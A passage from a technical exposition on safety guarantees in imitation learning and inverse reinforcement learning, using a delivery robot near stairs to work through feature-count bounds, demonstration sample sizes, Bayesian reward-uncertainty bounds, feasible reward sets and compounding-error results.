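Listing hazards separately loosens the bound further. If each of the building's 500 hazards has its own feature with a weight of −999, the absolute weights total about 500,000, and a tolerance of 0.01 allows a loss equivalent to 5,000 deliveries per trip. A single accident is equivalent to losing only 1,000 deliveries, so the bound rules out nothing. Using one feature for all irreversible accidents would keep the total at 1,000.

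The bound is loose partly because the weights are unknown. The theorem must cover every possible reward, including one that depends only on which side of the corridor the robot uses. An engineer who knows that a fall is as bad as losing 1,000 deliveries can set a different tolerance for each feature. With tolerances of 0.0001 for falls and 0.01 for everything else, the loss is at most 999 × 0.0001 + 1 × 0.01, or about 0.11 deliveries per trip.

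*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes matching the demonstrator's whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. It measures the mismatch by Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which returns would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. This can matter a great deal when the demonstrator's own returns vary. But the robot's demonstrator scores exactly 1 on every trip, so the distance is the learner's average shortfall. Like the average return, it is the same for the policy that falls at every open door as for the harmless one that misses some deliveries.

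### How many demonstrations a small tolerance needs

The engineer has to estimate the demonstrator's feature counts from N recorded trips. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of such an average. For a feature whose total per trip lies between 0 and 1, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). With k features, the chance that at least one estimate is off by that much is at most k times larger. Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

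N = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten features and 95% confidence, a tolerance of ε requires about 3/ε² demonstrations. A tolerance of 0.01 requires about 30,000, and a tolerance of 0.0001 requires about 300 million.

With ten features, Abbeel and Ng's own theorem requires 40 times as many demonstrations, or about 1.2 million for a tolerance of 0.01. It requires more because it bounds the length of the vector of all the feature errors and reserves half of ε for the learner's failure to match the estimate exactly.

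Brown and Niekum show how weak such bounds can be with little data. Given the scale of the rewards in their grid world, no two policies could differ by more than 20, yet a Hoeffding-style bound was 142.59 with one demonstration and 47.53 with nine. Getting the bound below 1 would have taken more than 20,000 demonstrations. Learning can take far fewer, as Abbeel and Ng's two-minute driving demonstrations showed. The larger number of demonstrations is needed to guarantee the result in advance for any reward of the assumed form.

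Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events. If an event has probability μ, its observed frequency over N trips has a typical error of √(μ(1 − μ)/N). This error is largest when μ is one half, and Hoeffding's bound has to cover that case. If the event happens on only about a fraction ε of trips, the typical error is about √(ε/N), which shrinks to ε once N reaches 1/ε. Sharper results such as Bernstein's inequality use this smaller error to give tighter bounds. When the recordings contain no falls, the zero-failure limits from the previous section apply directly. If the 5% risk of error is divided equally among ten features, bounding the probability of a fall by ε takes about 5.3/ε trips.

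| Tolerance, ε | Loss allowed per trip, in deliveries | Falls allowed | Demonstrations needed (Hoeffding) | Fall-free demonstrations needed to limit the fall count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 in 100 trips | 30,000 | 530 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 million | 5,300 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 million | 53,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 30 billion | 530,000 |

The reduction in required samples applies only to features that are almost always absent or almost always present. Moulin and colleagues construct a problem in which the demonstrator spends slightly more than half its time in a good state and slightly less than half in a bad one. The learner needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² to tell the two apart, even if it can experiment in the environment without limit. When the recordings include actions and the demonstrator always takes the same action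 in a given state, behavior cloning needs only about 1/ε samples.

Even with the sharper numbers, the engineer needs 53,000 recordings without a fall to show that the demonstrator falls on fewer than 1 trip in 10,000. That many recordings would include about five open doors on average, with only a 0.5% chance of including none. A dataset large enough to support a tolerance as small as the hazard's frequency will therefore probably include the hazard.

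### What the bound implies at the edge of the stairs

Let p be the probability that the learner reaches the edge on a given trip, and q the probability that it falls once it is there. Its fall count is then p × q. If a feature marks the fall, the model is right and the demonstrator never falls, a tolerance of ε on the fall count means that

p × q ≤ ε

For the open door, p is 1 in 10,000 under every policy, so q can be as large as ε/0.0001. Any tolerance of 0.0001 or more allows q to be 1, so the bound does not restrict what the robot does at the open door. A tolerance of 0.00001 limits the robot to falling at no more than one open door in ten.

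With the door closed, p depends on the learner, which can satisfy the bound by staying away from the edge or by acting safely there. A robot that drifts to the edge on 1 trip in 50 and falls half the time has an expected fall count of 0.01, which exceeds any smaller tolerance. Feature matching therefore has some bearing on states that the demonstrator avoided. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) make the related point in *Online Apprenticeship Learning* that a learner that has to keep its visitation distribution close to the demonstrator's must find its way back from unfamiliar states, while behavior cloning leaves its actions there undetermined.

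The claim is correct if no feature marks the fall or if the model omits the way it happens. In either case, a smaller ε does not help. For example, the model omits the wet landing because the engineer built it before the cleaner arrived, so the computed fall count is for a building with dry floors.

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) determine which policies can be certified as safe from their feature counts when nobody has specified the safety limits. They assume that each limit applies to the expected total of some unknown cost, each cost is a weighted sum of known features, and all the demonstrators respect the limits. Any policy whose feature counts are a weighted average of the demonstrators' counts must then respect the limits too. For any other policy, some combination of costs and limits fits all the demonstrations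 but is violated by that policy. For example, if one of the features marks being at the edge, a robot that spends more time there than any demonstrator did can't be certified as safe, even if it never makes a mistake there, because the demonstrations can't rule out a limit on time spent at the edge.

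## What demonstrations reveal about the reward of unvisited states

A bound on feature counts treats every reward of the assumed form alike, although demonstrations make some far more plausible than others. Demonstrations can even provide evidence about states the demonstrator never entered, because a demonstrator who could have entered a state and didn't probably had a reason to avoid it.

### Avoidance as evidence

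Suppose the delivery robot's usual route bends around the stairwell, and a shortcut across the landing would save 20 steps. The owner cares a little about time and values each saved step at 0.001 of a delivery, so the time saved is worth 0.02 of a delivery. A robot taking the shortcut falls once in 1,000 crossings. The demonstrator knows all this and takes the long way on every trip.

If a fall costs C deliveries, each crossing costs 0.001 × C on average. A demonstrator who always takes the better route must therefore have

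0.001 × C ≥ 0.02, so C ≥ 20

Although nobody crossed the landing and nothing fell in the recordings, they imply that a fall is at least as bad as losing 20 deliveries. Behavior cloning would have learned from them only to turn at the corner.

Real demonstrators make mistakes, so Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses a softer rule. It starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible reward before anyone looks at the recordings, and updates it to a posterior. Brown and Niekum use the standard assumption about how a demonstrator with reward R chooses an action:

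P(a | s, R) = e^(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward, and the sum runs over all available actions b. β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks actions at random, and when β is large the demonstrator almost always picks the best one. The calculation below uses β = 50 for the choice between the two routes.

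| Cost of a fall, in deliveries | Chance of taking the long way on one trip | Chance of taking it on ten trips in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 98% | 83% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Ten detours are strong evidence that a fall is bad, but they don't show whether it is as bad as losing a thousand deliveries or a million, because a demonstrator would take the long way in either case.

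The inference also depends on what the learner and the demonstrator know. If the learner's model has a wall where the landing is, the detour looks forced, and the learner can infer nothing about the landing's reward from it. A demonstrator who had never noticed the shortcut would also produce the same recordings as one who was afraid of the stairs.

When these conditions hold, what the learner infers from the shortcut can also apply to the open door. If the reward has a single feature for all falls, the learner has inferred that falling is bad, and a planner with a correct model can find the safe action at the edge even though nobody demonstrated it. Behavior cloning has no comparable way to generalize from the shortcut to the door.

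### When no recorded choice depended on the state

An engineer might suspect that a fall is worse when the door is open, because someone may be carrying furniture down the stairs and the robot could hit them. The engineer therefore gives falls at an open door their own feature. The owner assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a fall whether the door is open or closed, but the learner has no access to that information.

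Suppose the door was closed on every recorded trip. Let V be the value of being at the edge with the door open. The door opens on 1 trip in 10,000 whatever the robot does, so V adds the same amount to Q(s, a) for every action in the corridor. This multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator of P(a | s, R) by the same factor, which cancels, so the probability of the recordings is the same for every value of V.

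By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the recordings. If that probability doesn't depend on the penalty for an open-door fall, and the prior treats this penalty as independent of the other weights, the posterior over the penalty equals its prior, however many trips past a closed door are recorded.

### A high-confidence bound from sampled rewards

Brown and Niekum's method turns a posterior over rewards into a bound on how much a policy could lose. They use a uniform prior over all feature weights whose absolute values add up to 1. The posterior has no simple formula, so they sample from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the sampler proposes slightly different weights, solves for the best policy under them to obtain the Q values, and accepts or rejects the weights based on how well they explain the demonstrations.

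For each sampled reward Rᵢ, the computer then calculates the loss of the policy under evaluation, π:

Zᵢ = (expected return of the best policy under Rᵢ) − (expected return of π under Rᵢ)

The calculation never uses the demonstrator's own return, so fragments of demonstrations are enough.

Sorting the losses from smallest to largest gives an estimate of the value at risk, a term from finance. A fraction α of the sampled rewards give losses no larger than the value at risk at level α. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the estimate is the 950th loss in the sorted list.

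A second run of the sampler would produce a slightly different 950th loss. To allow for this, Brown and Niekum move a little further up the sorted list. With M samples and 95% confidence, they take the loss at position

k = Mα + 1.645 × √(Mα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

For 1,000 samples, this is the 961st loss. The formula treats the samples as independent, but successive steps of a Markov chain resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

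The level α is a share of the posterior over rewards, and the 95% confidence covers random error from sampling. Neither accounts for a bad prior, and a bad prior matters a great deal for a hazard that is missing from the demonstrations.

Take the policy that falls at every open door and is otherwise the best possible. Suppose the recordings show that deliveries are good, but not how large their weight is compared with that of an open-door fall. Under the uniform prior, the chance that such a fall is more than t times as bad as a delivery is good equals

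1 / (2 × (1 + t))

The 2 is there because the prior assigns probability one half to falling being good. The policy's loss per trip, measured in deliveries, is 0.0001 × (1 + t), so the value at risk is 0.001 at the 95% level and 0.005 at the 99% level, while the true loss is 0.1. With more samples, the estimates of these two quantiles would be more precise but no closer to 0.1. The prior gives a fall as bad as the real one a chance of only 1 in 2,000, so a bound that covers it needs either an α of at least 0.9995 or a prior that gives catastrophes more probability.

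Scaling the weights can make this worse. If the true weights add up to 1, a delivery has a weight of only 0.001. Brown and Niekum set β to 100 for perfect demonstrations. With that β, the formula predicts that a demonstrator with the true reward would choose delivering a parcel over not delivering it 52% of the time. Ten deliveries in a row are then about 600 times more probable under a reward that gives deliveries half of the total weight. Ordinary deliveries, which have nothing to do with the stairs, would count as evidence that falls are not very bad. A larger β would solve the problem, but the right value depends on how bad a fall is, which is what the engineer is trying to learn.

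### The grid and driving experiments

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids. Each cell had one of eight features, and the learner inferred the features' weights from demonstrations. For policies learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the bound at the 95% level averaged 0.94 with one demonstration, 0.25 with five and 0.13 with nine. It was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials. The bound at the 99% level was slightly looser, at 1.14, 0.29 and 0.15, and never fell below the true loss. With nine demonstrations, the Hoeffding-style bound was more than 300 times as large as either.

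These results are impressive, but the test favored the method in one respect. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, so the prior was correct by construction. Under that distribution, grids in which one kind of terrain was a thousand times worse than the rest would have been rare.

The results also depended on β. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, a β of 50 often produced bounds below the true loss, because the method treated the demonstrator's errors as preferences. Values between 1 and 10 worked well. Earlier studies had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, and Brown and Niekum left the tuning of β to future work.

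The method also ranked the three driving policies correctly, unlike the worst-case feature-count bound. Its bounds at the 95% level were 0.85 for the safe driver, 1.09 for the policy that ignored other cars and 2.44 for the one that tried to hit them.

The demonstrator's avoidance of other cars explains the improvement. The demonstration contained no collisions, but the demonstrator repeatedly had to choose between a lane with a car in it and a lane without one. Those choices make little sense unless collisions are bad. By contrast, the recorded demonstrator never had to respond to the open door.

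In another of their experiments, a single demonstration on a small grid showed that red cells were less desirable than white ones, but not by how much. Under the most likely reward, red cells were only marginally worse, and the best policy from a second starting point crossed them. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one state at a time, always making the change that most reduced the 99% value at risk, until no change reduced it further. The final policy avoided the red cells because the demonstration had shown that they were bad and the prior left a large enough chance that they were very bad.

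### A do-nothing policy in Seaquest

Sampling rewards in this way is slow, because the computer has to solve a planning problem for every proposal. In an Atari game, that takes more than ten hours per sample. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, introduced a faster method called Bayesian REX, which learns from rankings. If R(τ) is the total reward of demonstration τ, the probability that a person ranks τ₂ above τ₁ is

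e^(β R(τ₂)) / ( e^(β R(τ₁)) + e^(β R(τ₂)) )

This requires no planning. A neural network trained in advance on the demonstrations converts the game's images into 64 features, and the sampler varies only the weights on those features. A laptop can generate 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

The learner received 12 mediocre demonstrations of each game, ranked by score, but not the scores themselves. Brown and colleagues evaluated each policy by calculating its expected return under every sampled reward and reporting the 5th percentile as a 95% lower bound. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they evaluated four stages of a partly trained agent, A to D, and a policy that never does anything.

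| Policy | Actual score | Length in steps | Predicted mean return | 95% lower bound | Lower bound after one more demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 338.6 | 1,077.8 | 24.3 | 10.8 | −0.5 |
| B | 827.2 | 2,214.1 | 53.6 | 24.1 | 2.0 |
| C | 872.2 | 2,248.5 | 56.0 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| D | 887.6 | 2,264.5 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 99,994.0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −578.2 |

The do-nothing policy scored no points, yet its lower bound was 33 times that of the best player. Brown and colleagues explain that most rewards learned from Atari games encourage longer play, and that a player who does nothing in Seaquest can survive for a very long time. The table supports this. The predicted mean divided by the length is 0.0247 per step for the do-nothing policy and 0.0246 for D, so the learned reward measured little more than how long play lasted.

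Taking a low percentile did not help, because nearly all the rewards sampled from the posterior mistakenly assigned value to idle survival. Better demonstrations of a game also tend to last longer, so a reward for surviving explains the rankings about as well as a reward for scoring, and nothing in the 12 demonstrations distinguished the two.

The remedy was to add one more ranked demonstration, a 3,000-step segment of the do-nothing policy, and run the sampler again. The lower bound fell from 842.5 to −578.2. This worked because somebody had already thought of the policy, run it and recognized that it was bad. Running a bad policy is harmless in a video game. With a robot that misbehaves only at an open door, someone would have to find the fault first and might lose a robot demonstrating it.

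The bound did better in some other games. In Beam Rider, the do-nothing policy had the highest predicted mean, 102.5, but its lower bound of −1,557.1 indicated that it was a poor policy. In Breakout, the bound wrongly placed the do-nothing policy slightly above the weakest trained agent, at 1.0 versus 0.5. It also underrated an excellent Breakout policy, which scored 401 points but received a lower bound of −370.2, probably because the best demonstration had scored only 32 and no ranking showed whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good. One ranked run of each policy corrected both errors.

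Other ways of measuring uncertainty also gave mixed results in Seaquest. An ensemble of five separately trained networks gave the do-nothing policy by far the lowest bound, but it also ranked A, the weakest player, above B, C and D. A method that randomly switches off parts of one network put the do-nothing policy's lower bound at 10,478.5 and D's at 214.2. Brown and colleagues caution that their own bounds are safe only if the features, the sampling and the rankings are good. They leave it to future work to detect when a relevant feature is missing.

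Later work lets the learner choose where each extra demonstration starts. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) observe that risky situations may be rare in naturally recorded data. For every state and action, their learner estimates whether its current policy is correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with that action. It then picks the starting state where it expects a demonstration to reduce its uncertainty about those labels the most.

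For the delivery robot, that could mean opening the door, placing the robot at the edge and asking the demonstrator to take over. One such demonstration may be enough to reveal the safe action, even if it doesn't show whether a fall is as bad as losing 100 deliveries or 1,000. Bajgar and colleagues draw this distinction because a learner that already knows which action is better may not need to know by how much. They also show that choosing the wrong states to ask about can waste every query. One earlier method asks about states where the demonstrator's action is hard to predict, so it can get stuck on a "jail" state where all actions are equally good and there is nothing to learn.

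The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible. This probability is again over the posterior. The method also assumes that the learner is given the transition rule and the demonstrator's reliability, so it can query the open door only if the door is in its model.

### The set of rewards that fit the demonstrations

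A learner can avoid choosing a prior by keeping the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Earlier definitions required the demonstrator's action to be the best one in every state. Demonstrations can't confirm this for states the demonstrator never reaches. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) require only that the demonstrator's expected return from the start be the highest possible, so what the demonstrator would do in unvisited states is irrelevant.

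The reward in unvisited states still matters, because a big enough reward on the landing would make the detour a mistake. The learner can rule out such a reward only if it knows that the robot could have reached the landing. Lazzati and colleagues assume that the learner has a second set of recordings besides the demonstrations, possibly from a policy that explores more. Even unlimited recordings reveal the transition rule only for the states and actions they contain.

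They therefore replace the feasible set with two sets that the learner can estimate. The smaller contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal under every transition rule consistent with the recordings, and the larger contains those that do so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them.

Suppose nobody has recorded what happens when the robot turns toward the landing. A reward of 5 for standing there belongs to the larger set, because an invisible gate might block the way, but not to the smaller set, because there might be no gate. If the exploratory recordings covered every state and action, the two sets would coincide.

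The PIRLO algorithm allows for the error that comes with finite data by estimating two sets of rewards. With high probability, the smaller set contains only feasible rewards and the larger set contains every feasible reward. An engineer can use these sets to check whether a proposed reward is feasible, infeasible or undetermined. Feasibility is a weak requirement, however, because a reward of zero everywhere always meets it. The number of demonstrations needed for the guarantee also grows roughly in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest state that the demonstrator visits. For a door that opens once in 10,000 trips, that again means tens of thousands of recordings.

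Lazzati and colleagues also prove a negative result for the most common situation, in which the learner has only the recordings of a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state and step. Those recordings contain no information about where any other action leads. For all the learner knows, another action a leads to the same next state as the demonstrator's action, a_D. The two would then have equally good futures, and the demonstrator's choice could be optimal only if its immediate reward were at least as high:

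r(s, a_D) ≥ r(s, a)

Every reward in the smaller set has this property in every state that the demonstrator visits. Such a reward cannot describe a demonstrator who accepts a lower reward now for a larger benefit later, like a robot that takes 20 extra steps to avoid the stairs. As Lazzati and colleagues note, this makes inverse reinforcement learning more like behavior cloning, with the same limitations. A reward of 0 for each demonstrated action and −1 for any other always makes the demonstrator optimal, but it cannot be used to choose an action in a state where none was demonstrated.

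The restriction does not apply to an action if the learner knows its consequences and they differ from those of the demonstrator's action. The detour around the landing was informative because the learner knew where the shortcut led.

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) measure how well a reward fits by how far the demonstrator's return under it falls short of the best possible, rather than by a yes-or-no test. In their example, someone offered a muffin, a cake or a soup takes the muffin. One reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0, and another swaps the values of the cake and the soup. Both fit equally well, with a shortfall of 0.01, because choosing the muffin doesn't show which of the other two the person prefers.

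This matters in an emergency. Suppose an obstacle forces the robot to either scrape a wall or brake so hard that it drops its parcel. If the demonstrator never did either, the demonstrations do not show which is worse, and that has to be determined from other knowledge.

The demonstrator's shortfall can be impossible to learn from fixed data. *Reward Compatibility* proves this with two small worlds. In both, the demonstrator always takes the first of two actions, which leads to a state worth 0. The second action leads to the same state in one world, where the shortfall is 0, and to a state worth 1 in the other, where the shortfall is 1. Both worlds produce identical recordings, so the learner can't tell them apart however many it collects. The paper therefore defines a best and a worst value for the shortfall, given what the recordings cover.

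### Turning ignorance into caution

A robot has to act even when the data leave many rewards feasible. The usual practice is to pick one of them and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to this and propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over all feasible rewards. They call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. If it is too large, the engineer has to collect more information or accept a weaker guarantee.

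How cautious this makes the robot depends on how the engineer defines the loss. When the task is to plan a policy, Lazzati and Metelli define the loss as the shortfall from the best policy under the same reward. Suppose the recordings are consistent with any reward from −1,000 to +1,000 for an open-door fall. The shortfall could then be as large as 999 deliveries' worth of reward for a robot that never falls, and 1,001 for one that always falls. The policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall makes the robot fall 49.95% of the time, which limits the shortfall to about 500.

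Nobody would want that robot, because everybody knows that a fall is never better than a delivery. The demonstrations did not supply this fact, but once the engineer adds it as a constraint on the feasible set, the best policy is never to fall, and its worst-case shortfall at the open door is zero.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), reaches caution by a different rule. It starts from a reward function that a designer has written for a particular training environment. The robot does not take this reward literally. It assumes that the designer chose it because it led to good behavior in that environment, and infers which true rewards would explain the choice. The probability of the written reward, given a true reward, is proportional to

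e^(β × true return, in training, of the behavior that the written reward produces)

In their main example, the training map contains dirt, grass and a target, but no lava. The designer's weight for lava has no effect on behavior there, so the robot learns nothing about the true weight, and its posterior over that weight equals its prior. The delivery robot is in the same position with respect to the open door.

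The robot then encounters a map that contains lava. It samples rewards from the posterior, scores each route by its worst return under any of them, and takes the route with the best score. Some of the samples give lava a very low reward, so the robot goes around it. If it planned with the average of its possible rewards, it might treat lava as neutral and drive through.

This rule can work even with a prior that badly underestimates catastrophes. At the open door, the robot has to choose between a safe action and a fall. Under the uniform prior, falls are bad in half of the samples, and a single such sample rules out falling. With 20 samples, the chance of not having one is about 1 in a million. The size of the penalty matters only if being cautious means giving up some reward, for instance when the robot must decide whether a delivery is worth the risk of passing the stairs. A prior that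 underestimates the penalty for falls is then a problem again.

The robot also needs a feature that marks the unfamiliar thing. If its sensors cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, it will apply the well-established reward for dry floor and drive on. If it can see the difference, it may be too cautious, since a new carpet is just as unfamiliar as lava. If the owner carpets the only corridor, a robot that plans for the worst might stop delivering. Brown and colleagues add that the method is hard to apply to complex tasks because it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly as it infers the reward.

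This kind of caution also requires an alternative whose consequences the robot knows. On the lava map, there was a path around the lava. When the door opens opposite the stairwell, the robot cannot avoid being at the edge, and it can act cautiously only if it already knows which of its actions is safe.

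## Covariate shift and compounding errors

Behavior cloning trains a policy only on states that the demonstrator visited, and small steering errors can carry the robot into other states, such as the edge of the stairs with the door closed. Depending on the assumptions, theoretical results on the harm from such errors range from no growth with the length of the trip to exponential growth with the number of steps.

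### A shift that the policy causes

In statistics, covariates are the inputs to a prediction, and covariate shift is a change in the distribution of those inputs between training and use. A cloned policy's inputs are states, which follow the demonstrator's visitation distribution in training and the policy's own in use. Suppose the robot steers slightly too far to the right. Its next state is a little closer to the stairs than any in the recordings, so its next action is less reliable and may take it closer still.

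The robot's own actions cause this shift, while the building stays the same. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would cause no shift, so an engineer can reduce it by making the policy more accurate, and can measure it by running the policy in the building. The wet landing is a different problem, because even a perfect copy could encounter it. Neither step helps with it if nobody mopped the landing during the demonstrations or test runs.

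*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so the driver's previous action predicts the current one almost all the time. A policy that can see its own previous action may learn to repeat it, and it will then score well on recordings held back for testing. On the road, one mistaken tap of the brake becomes the input to the next decision, so the car keeps braking.

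Some researchers attribute this failure to causal confusion, meaning that the learner misidentified what caused the driver to brake. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner could observe all the relevant variables in the experiments behind that claim. In their view, limited data or a limited family of policies leads the learner to rely on a feature that predicts well in the recordings but whose distribution shifts badly when the learned policy drives. Either way, a test on held-out recordings can't detect the problem, because the driver produced the previous actions in those recordings too.

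### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator on an average fraction ε of the demonstrator's steps. Then

cost(π_L) ≤ cost(π_D) + H²ε

The H²ε bound comes from considering the learner's first disagreement with the demonstrator. Until then, the learner has taken the demonstrator's actions, so it reaches each state exactly as often as the demonstrator does. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most its error rate on the demonstrator's states at step t. These rates average ε over H steps, so the chance of any mistake during the trip is at most Hε. Nothing is known about the learner's behavior after a mistake, so the proof assumes the worst case,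 a cost of 1 on every remaining step. This adds at most H, so the expected extra cost is at most Hε × H = H²ε.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, at most one trip in ten contains a mistake, and the cost of such a trip is at most 100. The average extra cost is therefore at most 10 out of a possible 100. If each mistake added one unit of cost and had no further consequences, the average extra cost would be 0.1.

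The bound is tight. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which the learner's cost is exactly

(1 − Hε) × cost(π_D) + H²ε

and Foster and colleagues note that three states are enough. We can picture them as a start, a good state and a trap. The demonstrator moves from the start to the good state and stays there at no cost. The learner moves into the trap on 10% of trips, pays 1 on every step, and makes no other mistakes. Ten percent of one step in a hundred is an error rate of 0.001, and the average cost is 10.

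Errors can also compound without a trap. Ross and colleagues cite an earlier example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Suppose the program only has to repeat a yes-or-no value, and flips it by mistake once in 1,000 steps on average. After a flip, it repeats the wrong value until another mistake flips it back, so over 100 steps it gets an average of 4.7 values wrong.

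A limit of 1 on the loss per step excludes a fall that loses 1,000. Foster and colleagues give a more general bound, RHε, where R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible return. The robot's return ranges from −999 to 1, so R is 1,000, and with an error rate of 0.001 the bound allows an average loss as high as 100 deliveries per trip.

The policy that falls at every open door shows that this version is also tight. It disagrees with the demonstrator on one step in a million, so the bound is 1,000 × 100 × 0.000001 = 0.1, which is exactly its loss. The robot never drifts into unfamiliar states before its mistake. A fall is permanent, so a single error does as much damage as a long series of them.

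### Three regimes of difficulty

Behavior cloning often works much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Spencer and colleagues explain this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes. Their analysis assumes unlimited demonstrations, which separates compounding errors from errors caused by too little data.

In the "easy" regime, the learner's family of policies includes the demonstrator's policy, so with enough data the error rate falls to zero and no errors remain to compound.

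In the "Goldilocks" regime, the family does not include the demonstrator's policy, so some error always remains, but the demonstrator visits every state that the learner does, at least occasionally. Suppose the learner visits no state more than K times as often as the demonstrator. Its error rate on its own states is then at most Kε, and its extra cost is at most the smaller of

K × u × H × ε and H²ε

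Here u is the recoverability, the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the demonstrator takes over afterward.

In the "hard" regime, some error remains and the learner reaches states that the demonstrator never visits. The demonstrations contain no examples of recovering from these states, and the quadratic growth is unavoidable unless the demonstrator provides more help.

The edge of the stairs with the door closed can formally fall into the Goldilocks regime but behave like the hard one. Suppose again that the demonstrator drifts there once in ten million trips and the learner once in a thousand, so K is at least 10,000. Even if every mistake were easy to correct, with u = 1, the first expression would be 100 times as large as H²ε, so the demonstrator's rare visits do not improve the bound.

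With the door open, by contrast, K is 1 because every policy reaches the edge equally often, so there is no covariate shift. The difficulty is that the recordings contain few or no open doors, and an analysis that assumes unlimited demonstrations leaves out this problem.

Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems belong to the Goldilocks regime. They show that in this regime, a learner with an accurate simulator can reduce its extra cost to a multiple of H using only the original recordings. The simulator shows which states the learner visits, and training can give more weight to recordings from those states, but reweighting cannot help with a state that has no recordings.

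They also found that the standard benchmarks of the time were all in the easy regime, where plain behavior cloning did very well. Good results on those benchmarks were therefore no evidence that a method could handle the feedback loops engineers had seen in self-driving cars.

### Counting trips instead of steps

Foster and colleagues examined the easy regime with a limited number of demonstrations. They assume that the learner chooses from a class Π of policies that includes the demonstrator's, and that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state and step. If the learner minimizes the logarithmic loss, the average of −log π(a | s), then with probability at least 1 − δ

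J(π_D) − J(π_L) ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The horizon does not appear as a separate factor. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals H and the gap grows in proportion to H, where the older analysis of behavior cloning gave H².

The bound can still depend on the horizon H through the size of the policy class, |Π|. When a network uses the same parameters at every step, |Π| need not depend on H. But training a separate policy for each step makes ln|Π| H times as large, which restores the extra factor of H.

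The proof counts whole trips instead of steps. Let ρ be the share of trips on which the learner disagrees with the demonstrator at least once. A trip without a disagreement earns the same return, and any other trip loses at most R, so the gap is at most R × ρ. ρ is the same whether we count disagreements on the demonstrator's trips or on the learner's, because the two are identical until the first disagreement, so covariate shift adds nothing to the bound.

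What remains is to limit ρ from the recordings. In the simplest case, no policy in the class acts at random, and the learner picks any policy that matches all N recorded trips. A policy that disagrees on a fraction ρ of trips has a chance of (1 − ρ)^N of matching them all. With |Π| candidates, the chance that any policy this bad slips through is at most |Π| times larger. Setting that equal to δ gives approximately

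ρ = ln(|Π|/δ) / N

With a single candidate and δ = 0.05, this is about 3/N, the rule of three. A larger class makes it more likely that some bad policy will match the recordings by luck.

The choice of loss matters because training seldom produces a perfect match. An error rate of one step in a thousand could mean that 0.1% of trips go wrong at every step, or that 10% go wrong at one step each. A count of wrong steps can't distinguish the two, so the factor H returns. The logarithmic loss, summed over a trip, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the whole recorded sequence of actions. Minimizing it therefore fits whole trips, and Foster and colleagues show that stopping slightly short of the minimum adds a loss proportional to R, with no factor of H.

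The result has two other important limits. If the class does not contain the demonstrator's policy and the best policy in it has an error rate of ε per step, the loss can again be as large as RHε. If the demonstrator makes random choices that affect the return, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so making it ten times tighter takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

To test the prediction, Foster and colleagues trained imitators in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beam Rider, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards to keep the demonstrator's average return at about 1. The gap did not grow with the horizon in Walker2d, and it shrank slightly in Beam Rider, perhaps because longer episodes contain more examples. The gap did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require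 a more complex policy and therefore a larger policy class. It also grew in a simple driving game, but less.

These experiments favored the theory because the demonstrators were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture, so the policy class was guaranteed to contain the demonstrator's policy. They also measured only average returns. Each evaluation used as many test runs as there were demonstrations, 500 in one case, which is far too few to expect to see a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

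### What the log-loss bound allows at the stairs

If the robot's engineer chooses from a million policies and wants 95% confidence, ln(|Π|/δ) is 16.8. The table uses the simple version of the bound, without Foster and colleagues' factor of 8.

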